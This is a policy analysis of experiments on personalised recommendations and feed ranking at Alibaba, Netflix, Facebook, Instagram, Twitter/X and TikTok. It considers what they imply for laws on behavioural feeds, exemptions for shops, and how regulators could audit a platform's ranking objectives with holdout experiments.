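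Some of the results suggest that other features matter too. Messaging was among the uses that participants most wanted to cut back, although chatting with friends doesn't require a recommender. In the study of American children, the largest difference in symptoms such as anxiety and depression was for addictive use of video games, many of which have no personalised feed. Personalisation could still make social media more addictive, but these findings do not show that it does. The Los Angeles jury also did not separate the features in its award.

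It may also be impossible to measure each feature's effect separately and add them up. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay does little harm when the next video is one the user wants, and more when it is merely hard to resist. Personalisation determines which kind of video plays next. Removing just one of the two features might therefore solve much of the problem or leave most of it in place.

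Researchers could randomly assign users to four versions of the same app, with behavioural ranking and endless scrolling each either on or off. This would show how much each feature increases the time users spend on the app, and whether the two together increase it by more than their separate effects combined. To tell an addictive feed from an engaging one, the researchers would also have to ask users which version they wanted for the following month and what they would give up to get it.

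## An experiment that removed personal data from a shopping homepage

On a summer day in 2019, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose products for the homepages of about half of 555,800 customers. These customers spent 81 per cent less through the homepage than the others did. But shoppers did most of their spending through search, and those without a personalised homepage searched more, so their combined spending through the homepage and search was only about 5 per cent lower. Small sellers lost more than large ones, because the homepage filled up with popular products.

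### The same algorithm with less data

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, wanted to measure what strict data protection rules might cost online commerce. When the first version appeared, four of the five authors worked at Alibaba, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, describe the experiment's design in detail and examine how the same customers used the search engine.

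The researchers ran the experiment on a day without major promotions, using a random subset of the people who visited the homepage recommendations. For the control group, the recommender used data about products, merchants and the customer, including the customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the treatment group, the same algorithm received only the product and merchant data, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time. Search worked as usual for both groups. The homepage recommendations contained no paid listings, so advertising could not distort the comparison.

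This was a harsher restriction than the EU KIDS Act would impose, because it removed all the recommender's data about a customer, including what she had provided deliberately. The closest legal equivalents are the feed without profiling under the Digital Services Act and the option in China of recommendations not based on individual characteristics. In *Blind Targeting* (2025), Korganbekova and Zuber found that smaller losses of data, which occur when customers clear their browsing history, also make recommendations worse at the online furniture shop Wayfair.

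### What customers made up by searching

The table shows averages per customer, except for orders, which are per 100 customers. Sales value is scaled so that the control group's total is 100.

| Measure | Homepage, with personal data | Homepage, without | Search, with personal data on the homepage | Search, without | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 116.9 | 77.9 | 120.1 | 128.6 | −13% |
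| Clicks | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 | −40% |
| Orders | 2.2 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 11.4 | −9% |
| Sales value | 13.0 | 2.5 | 87.0 | 92.6 | −5% |

The three results that people usually cite from this experiment apply only to the homepage. Customers viewed 33 per cent fewer products there and spent 81 per cent less. The click-through rate, the share of displayed products that customers clicked, fell by 75 per cent, from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent. Because customers also viewed fewer products, the number of clicks fell by 84 per cent.

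Extra searching made up for 53 per cent of the sales value lost on the homepage and 39 per cent of the lost orders, but only 7 per cent of the lost clicks. The figure for search spending is imprecise, so on a rough calculation the change in total spending could be anything from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. The fall in total orders is much more certain. The summary of Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) gives the result as an "81% decline in purchases" without mentioning the homepage. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that a ban on personal data would eliminate most online shopping.

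Even the fall in total sales does not measure lost welfare. Suppose a customer would pay up to 60 yuan for a kettle that costs 50. If she never sees it, sales fall by 50 yuan, but she is only 10 yuan worse off, and the seller loses only the profit. If she finds it after ten minutes of searching, sales do not fall, but she has lost that time. And if she would have bought it on impulse and regretted it, she is better off without the recommendation. The experiment also lasted only a day, so it missed later purchases, and it did not count purchases from other shops.

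### How popular products took over

Without personal data, the recommender shows every customer products that the average customer is likely to buy. Almost anyone might need bin bags, but mostly women buy dresses. Alibaba's furniture and groceries categories, which cover household goods such as pillows, tableware and bin bags, made up 13 per cent of the products that customers viewed on the personalised homepage and 83 per cent on the homepage without personal data. Views of clothes fell by 91 per cent.

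The number of products on the homepage fell from 4 million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90 per cent of the recommended slots, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches.

When the homepage showed customers fewer products from the category they had clicked on most in the past month, they viewed 10 per cent more products from that category through search. They did not search more in the other categories that had shrunk on the homepage. Search therefore made up for some of the missing products that customers already knew they wanted, but not for those they might have discovered. This matters most to people with unusual tastes, whose favourite products seldom appear on a list of bestsellers.

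The popular products also influenced what people wanted. Customers saw more than four times as many household goods on the homepage and then viewed 26 per cent more of them through search. The increase included customers who had previously shown little interest in these goods. They tended to use general search terms, as people do when they have no particular product in mind. A feed without personal data can therefore still create demand, but it pushes everyone towards the same products.

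Some of the loss may be due to the crude replacement. A company that had to manage without personal data would be unlikely to keep filling four-fifths of its homepage with household goods. It could reserve space for other categories, ask customers what they were looking for, or use human editors. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that platforms might redesign their recommendations. *The Editor and the Algorithm* reports an experiment on a news site in which an algorithm got about 4 per cent more clicks than editors overall, but fewer than they did when it had little personal data about the reader.

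The experiment may also understate the loss. The popularity figures came mainly from customers who still had personalised homepages. If everyone lost personalisation, the products at the top would receive most of the clicks and might become even more dominant. Recommenders have also improved since 2019. Alibaba's *AI Powers Large-scale Applications at the World’s Largest Shopping Festival* reports that generative AI has raised click-through by a double-digit percentage in some of the company's recommendations.

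### The sellers and buyers who lost most

CKGSB reports that small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 per cent of their homepage sales and leading sellers lost 79 per cent. If these two groups include every seller, smaller sellers' share of homepage sales fell from about 19 per cent to about 10 per cent. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary of the research, claims that large merchants were not significantly affected. That is hard to reconcile with a 79 per cent fall, unless they recovered most of the lost sales through search.

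Among buyers, the losses were greatest for women, people in smaller cities and towns, and newer customers. The result for newer customers is slightly surprising, because the recommender has the least data on them. But they may be less practised at finding products themselves, since Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better. CKGSB reports that customers with low purchasing power were also worse off.

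### Evidence from Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone. Netflix did not try this on its users. The researchers instead took 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Americans and built a model of what each person would watch on a given day:

Appeal of a title = fit with the user's past viewing + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

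The bonus is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles that people would probably watch anyway. Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results, so users who look identical in the data do not always see the same titles. The researchers used this variation, then tested their model against a separate experiment in which randomly chosen groups saw more of some categories and less of others. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

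According to the model, recommending only popular titles would make a user 12 per cent less likely to watch anything on a given day. A standard index of concentration, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, would rise by 42.5 per cent, roughly as if people spread their viewing over 30 per cent fewer titles. An algorithm like the one Netflix used a decade ago would reduce viewing by only 4 per cent, but it would raise concentration almost as much as recommending only popular titles. Moderately popular titles gain most from targeting, since hits appeal to nearly everyone and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

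Netflix's estimate of 12 per cent is much closer to Alibaba's 9 per cent fall in total orders than to the 81 per cent fall on its homepage. Both the 12 and 9 per cent figures include what people find by searching. The similarity could be a coincidence, because watching a film differs from placing an order, but both results suggest that losing personalisation affects a whole service far less than it affects one page. The Netflix estimate depends on the model, however, and Zielnicki and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger, because users would trust worse recommendations less.

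A later study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), used a randomised experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers to compare those whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days with those who received every update. The updates raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2 per cent. Viewing shifted from the top 5 per cent of titles towards the rest of the top half, while the bottom half hardly changed. Random assignment makes this good evidence about small improvements to a mature system, but the experiment did not test what would happen if Netflix gave up personalisation, which is the question that matters for most of the laws.

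Netflix employed or paid all the researchers in both studies, and they do not claim to have shown that users are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about consumer welfare. In the randomised experiment, which ran from February to April 2025, users who received the updates gave more positive ratings in total but gave them to a slightly smaller share of what they played.

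### What carries over to social media

Small creators are in a similar position to Alibaba's small sellers. A feed ranked by overall popularity would give most of its space to videos that already have large audiences. A feed of followed accounts would let a creator keep her audience but make it hard for her to reach new viewers, which would favour people who became well known before the law took effect. A feed that uses explicit signals to recommend strangers' videos, as the KIDS Act would allow, should harm small creators less.

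The smallest creators may lose less without behavioural ranking than those in the middle. Aridor and colleagues expect their model to apply to social media if mid-popularity items there generate enough data for a better algorithm to find their audience, while the least popular items still do not. If so, behavioural ranking helps creators with a few thousand potential fans most and does little for those whose videos almost nobody has watched. But the Netflix experiment tested improvements to existing personalisation, and Alibaba's results suggest that small sellers benefit a good deal from having any personalisation at all.

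Search is probably a poorer substitute for personalised recommendations on social media than in a shop. Alibaba's customers made up for a large part of their lost purchases by searching, but for few of their lost clicks, and scrolling through videos is more like browsing than buying.

The results also mean something different on social media. A shop that sells less to willing customers has probably served them worse, but a video app may serve people better when they watch less, if they had been watching more than they wanted to. Legislators who restrict behavioural feeds often hope for that reduction, so they can't count all the lost viewing as harm. They can't count all of it as benefit, because it includes videos people were glad to discover.

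### Whether to exempt shops

Legislators disagree about whether these rules should cover shops. California's SB 976 exempts services limited to commercial transactions and consumer reviews, and AB 1709 also has an exemption for commerce. China's off switch requirement applies to shops, and the EU requires very large online marketplaces as well as social networks to offer a feed without profiling.

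One argument for exempting shopping sites is that a customer has to decide that a product is worth its price, whereas the next video plays at no charge. Sales are therefore a better sign of what people want than watch time, although people also buy things they regret. Personalisation also supports the income of small businesses. California's legislature based its case for limits on lost sleep, depression and self-harm among young social media users, not on shopping.

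The best argument against an exemption is that people use a shopping homepage much as they use a social feed. Yuan and colleagues call Alibaba's homepage an "endless product feed". Customers in the control group viewed about 5,300 products there for every order they placed, compared with about 1,100 in search. Most of that activity was browsing, which price does not limit. The argument about small businesses also applies to creators who earn a living from their videos, and California's laws do not exempt them.

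Critics could also object that shops use personal data to set individual prices. The marketing scholar Xi Li concludes that personalised pricing can harm consumers under a monopoly and benefit them when companies compete, according to HKU Bulletin's *A Catch-22 for Consumers*. A limit on recommendations would not stop a shop from charging two people different prices for the same kettle, so personalised pricing needs its own rule.

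Exempting shopping sites from a ban on personalised recommendations is easier to justify than exempting them from a requirement to offer an off switch. A ban would take the recommendations away from customers who find them useful, and small sellers would lose sales. An off switch affects only the customers who use it, and someone who spends her evenings scrolling through products may want one as much as someone who scrolls through videos. California's exemption is at least narrow enough that a video app could not escape the law by adding a shop.

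## Experiments that changed how social media feeds are ranked

In late 2020, researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the apps and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change. In a later study, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry but also removed many posts from users' political opponents. These studies changed what a small share of users saw, so they are weak evidence of what creators would post if a law changed everyone's feed.

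### Three months of a chronological feed

The political scientist Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with Meta's researchers on the 2020 experiment. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, before and after the presidential election. A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

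People with the usual algorithm spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The chronological feed therefore reduced use by about 21 per cent (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Some of the saved time went to TikTok, YouTube and other sites (Fortune, 2023).

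The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These changes look smaller as counts than as percentages. Out of every 100 Facebook posts, the number from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6 to 4.4, and uncivil posts fell from about 3.2 to 1.8. Facebook users also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

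None of this had a significant effect on political knowledge, opinions on issues or affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party). Meta took the results as support for its view that its platforms are not to blame for polarisation. In a draft blog post, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that there was little evidence that "social media" causes harmful polarisation. Michigan Public's *New study shows just how Facebook's algorithm shapes conservative and liberal bubbles* (2023) reports that the published version refers only to "key features of Meta's platforms alone". This narrower claim is closer to what the researchers tested. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, said the experiment cannot show what the world would have been like without social media over the previous 10 to 20 years.

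The same project tested a narrower change on Facebook, removing reshared posts from participants' feeds. This cut political news in the feed by more than half and material from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. But participants knew less about the news afterwards, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Their political attitudes did not change.

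### Emergency changes during the experiment

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm, some to make unreliable news less visible. The published study did not mention them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that readers may therefore have attributed the effects of these emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

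For every 100 views of untrustworthy material in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59, a gap of 41 per cent. If the emergency changes had reduced views of such material in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would have produced about 78 (59 / 0.76), a gap of only 22 per cent. But the fall began on 3 November and so affected only the last 51 of the 91 days. On a rough estimate, the gap with the ordinary algorithm would therefore have been about 32 per cent.

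Even on these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm showed people less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed did. The calculation also treats two different measures as the same. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, whereas the 2020 study counted posts from sources with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also do not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

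The dispute matters for legislation because a purely chronological feed removes both a company's general ratings of posts and its predictions about the user. California's SB 976 restricts only the predictions, so a platform could still rank unreliable sources lower in a teenager's feed.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's algorithm with users' own judgments. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. Each participant's browser collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They showed each participant both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the participant wanted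 to see tweets like it.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones. If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
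| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet attacks the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

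Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with an algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. But participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 for each participant. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's feed, and more happiness.

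The feed ranked by readers' stated preferences was also less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side. It did not improve readers' opinions of their opponents significantly more than Twitter's ranking did. The EU KIDS Act could likewise lead to minors seeing fewer posts from political opponents, since it would give explicit preferences the most weight in their feeds, although this study included only adults.

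A small change to the ranking largely avoided the problem. Suppose a reader sees 20 tweets and wants more like 14 of them. All 14 get the same score, but the feed has room for only ten. The original method chose among them at random. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets that did not attack political opponents, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

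This part of the study was exploratory, and 20 tweets are far fewer than a platform can draw on. The algorithm had selected about half of the 20 for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other political side. A platform with more tweets to choose from might be able to give people what they want without narrowing the range of political views they see as much.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

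Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The table compares the results from the two halves of their 2023 experiment, in percentage points. Before the experiment, about 1,200 participants used the chronological feed and about 3,760 used the algorithmic one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
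|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. A shortage of participants cannot explain the difference, because the second half had three times as many participants as the first.

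A better explanation is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this may also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment did not change attitudes, because its participants had used ranked feeds for years.

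The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they liked to control what they saw. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry.

If the explanation is right, letting users turn the algorithm off could have different effects from requiring it to be off by default, even if both leave users with a chronological feed. An existing user who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to, while a new user who starts without it chooses accounts free of its influence. Platforms could reduce the difference by letting users review the accounts they followed from recommendations.

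X's chronological feed had a larger share of posts from news organisations than its algorithmic feed (26.7 per cent compared with 11.3 per cent) and a smaller share from political activists. On Facebook, however, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy sources. The effect of a chronological feed on quality seems to depend on whom people follow and what the algorithm had been doing before. On X, neither switching to the chronological feed nor switching to the algorithmic one had a significant effect on wellbeing.

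### Other rankings, controls and limits for teenagers

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether a platform could reduce hostility without giving up a ranked feed. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension rearranged what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants received either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

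- One moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved insulting or outraged posts down.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that an AI model expected people in both parties to value.
- The last added reliable news on subjects that interested the user.

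Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a fall of this size would reverse roughly two and a half years of growth.

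Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform can therefore make its feed less hostile without greatly reducing the time people spend on it. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their wellbeing did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

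Experiments on individual controls are rarer. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes tests on TikTok with accounts that the researchers operated. The For You feed responded to both explicit and implicit signals. Clicking "not interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove unwanted material, but the researchers considered the button's placement unintuitive. The European Commission found that the button's effect wore off. Both findings could be true, since the most effective control can still be weak. The tests do not show how often real users find the button or whether they are happier after using it.

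No published experiment seems to have randomly given minors differently ranked feeds. A British pilot in 2026 tested limits on access instead. It followed 309 households with children aged 13 to 17 for a month, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. Some were limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, some had no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and others removed selected apps.

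The UK government (2026) found that teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and family life. Many thought 15 minutes was too short for a proper conversation, and the group with that limit broke it most often. The study was qualitative and relied on what families reported, so it cannot reliably measure the size of these benefits. It also did not change how feeds were ranked, so it is stronger evidence for curfews and time limits than for a ban on behavioural feeds.

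### What happens when everyone's feed changes

An experiment that changes a few people's feeds leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Participants still talk to friends who use the normal feed, and creators still make posts for it. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that such experiments may miss the largest effects, because ranking by engagement gives politicians and publishers a reason to produce divisive material. Iyer worked on this problem at Facebook for more than four years.

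Creators would ignore an experiment but might respond to a law. In an example with invented numbers, a creator can make an angry video or a calm one. Under engagement ranking, the angry video would get 100,000 views and the calm one 60,000. Under a new ranking, the angry video would get 20,000 and the calm one 50,000.

| Share of viewers with the new ranking | Views of the angry video | Views of the calm video |
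|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,200 | 59,900 |
| 10% | 92,000 | 59,000 |
| 60% | 52,000 | 54,000 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The calm video becomes the better choice only when about 57 per cent of viewers have the new ranking. An experiment on 1 per cent of users would miss this change. An off switch that few people use would not cause it, and a rule for under-16s might affect only creators with a young audience.

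The same reasoning can count against a law. In a chronological feed, an account gets more space by posting more often. If someone follows 19 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 38 times a day, that one account fills two-thirds of her feed. Most accounts keep posting at their normal rate during a short experiment, but if every feed were chronological, companies, campaigners and spammers would have a reason to post every half-hour.

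Iyer and Schroeder point out that a chronological feed has no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". They add that much depends on what a platform includes. A feed of every post from every group and page a person has joined would be poor, while a feed of original posts from friends might be good. A platform could also limit each account to a few posts a day, which would not require profiling.

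Attitudes may take longer to change than these studies allow. People's views on subjects they care about tend to be stable, so three months with a different feed may do little when their other sources of information stay the same. Iyer and Schroeder recommend also asking about specific experiences, such as whether someone saw something upsetting, because the answers change sooner. Still, the null result of the 2020 experiment is evidence against the claim that ranking has large and rapid effects on polarisation.

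Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would adapt and users would influence one another. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and researchers cannot easily assign whole societies to different feeds. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking promotes, for example by adding a compassionate opening to an otherwise hostile post.

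### Keeping personalisation but changing its target

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by researchers and industry experts, argues that legislators don't have to choose between today's feeds and non-personalised ones. It proposes keeping personalisation but optimising it for "long-term user value", which the institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". A platform could measure this by asking people whether a post was worth their time, or whether they were satisfied with the past month.

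The cooking enthusiast's feed shows how this would work. By the third round of the earlier example, the recipe scored 2.0 and the crash clip 2.7. Suppose the platform surveys some users and learns to predict whether a person will be glad to have seen a video. For her, it predicts a 70 per cent chance for the recipe and 20 per cent for the crash clip. The new score is

New score = old score + v × P(glad to have seen it)

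where v is the weight of the survey prediction. If v is 1, the recipe scores 2.7 and the crash clip 2.9, so she still sees the crash clip first. The recipe wins only if v is above 1.4. A company could therefore say truthfully that it uses surveys and still give them too little weight to matter.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that predicted survey answers are already common in ranking and can make users more likely to return. But most people never answer a survey, so companies have far less survey data than data on clicks and watch time, and engagement still dominates ranking.

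Engagement has some value as a signal. Stray told Tech Policy Press that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. The *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that habit could also bring people back, which is a reason to ask users what they value as well as count their visits. Facebook's experience suggests that small changes to what a feed optimises for can help. According to Iyer and Schroeder, the company reduced the weight of comments and reshares after internal studies found that removing some engagement incentives led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation and violent material.

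Changing the target fits poorly with many of the laws on behavioural feeds. To predict what a person will be glad to have seen, a platform would probably use her past behaviour, including watch time. New York's Act would treat the result as an addictive feed, and AB 1709 would ban it for a 14-year-old even if she and everyone like her valued it. The KIDS Act would allow the surveys but turn off the use of watch time by default. These laws regulate the data used to rank a feed, whereas *Better Feeds* mainly addresses what the ranking is meant to achieve.

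Limiting a recommender's inputs is easier to enforce and does not require anyone to define what makes time on a platform valuable. Changing what the recommender optimises for preserves more of what people like about personalisation, but it relies on the company to measure value honestly. The institute combines the two approaches for minors. Platforms would optimise minors' feeds for long-term value by default, and would have to use a non-personalised feed if they did not know enough about what benefits those users.

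The institute has also written a model bill. According to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, the bill would require platforms to let users state their preferences clearly and to take all reasonable steps to follow them. The article says Minnesota has passed a law with a similar aim, which limits optimisation that ignores users' stated preferences.

### How a regulator could check the target

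A regulator could start with the company's documents. Under the institute's proposals, platforms would publish the data and weights they use, their measures of long-term value, and the measures they use to judge the teams that design the feed. The team measures may be the most revealing, because a company that says it optimises for satisfaction but promotes engineers for increasing time spent gives its staff a reason to neglect the official target.

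*Better Feeds* also calls for "holdout" experiments, because documents cannot show what the feed does to people. A company would exempt a random group of users from changes to the feed for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them.

Suppose a company keeps 1 per cent of its 10 million users on January's ranking and gives everyone else each update. In December, an outside firm asks 10,000 people in each group whether they were glad of the time they spent on the app. People who received the updates use the app 8 per cent more, but only 58 per cent of them say yes, compared with 62 per cent of the other group. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points. The updates have therefore increased engagement and reduced satisfaction, and the regulator can ask the company to explain or reverse them.

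The company could distort such a test by, for example, surveying people just after a funny video or leaving out those who had deleted the app. The regulator should therefore approve the questions and their timing in advance, and the survey should include everyone assigned to a group in January, even those who later quit.

The emergency changes of 2020 suggest another safeguard. A company should keep a dated log of every significant change to either group's feed, including those that look minor, because otherwise an auditor cannot know what the experiment compared. In the sleep campaign described earlier, Luo and colleagues estimate that the platform altered at most one in 400 recommendations, yet late-night use rose by nearly 15 per cent.

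Safety fixes should be exempt from holdouts. TikTok reportedly withheld protection against harmful repetition from about 10 per cent of its users, and a strict 12-month holdout could require something similar. A regulator could let companies give urgent fixes to both groups and record the date. This would make the effect of the fix harder to measure, but that is a reasonable trade-off for protecting the people in the holdout.

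A holdout measures only the effects of changes made since it began. If January's ranking already encouraged overuse, both groups would be affected and the comparison would not reveal the harm. The regulator could make better comparisons if the experiment also included one group with a non-profiled feed and another with a feed ranked mainly by survey answers. Outside researchers could check the results with browser extensions or test accounts, as they did on X and TikTok.

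Even this would not show how creators adapt, because all the groups would share the same supply of posts. The institute also wants platforms to publish regular samples of their most widely seen public posts and of what people see in a typical session. If a platform changed its target for everyone, a regulator could use these samples to see whether creators had started making different kinds of posts. Other events, such as an election, would also affect the samples, making them weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.
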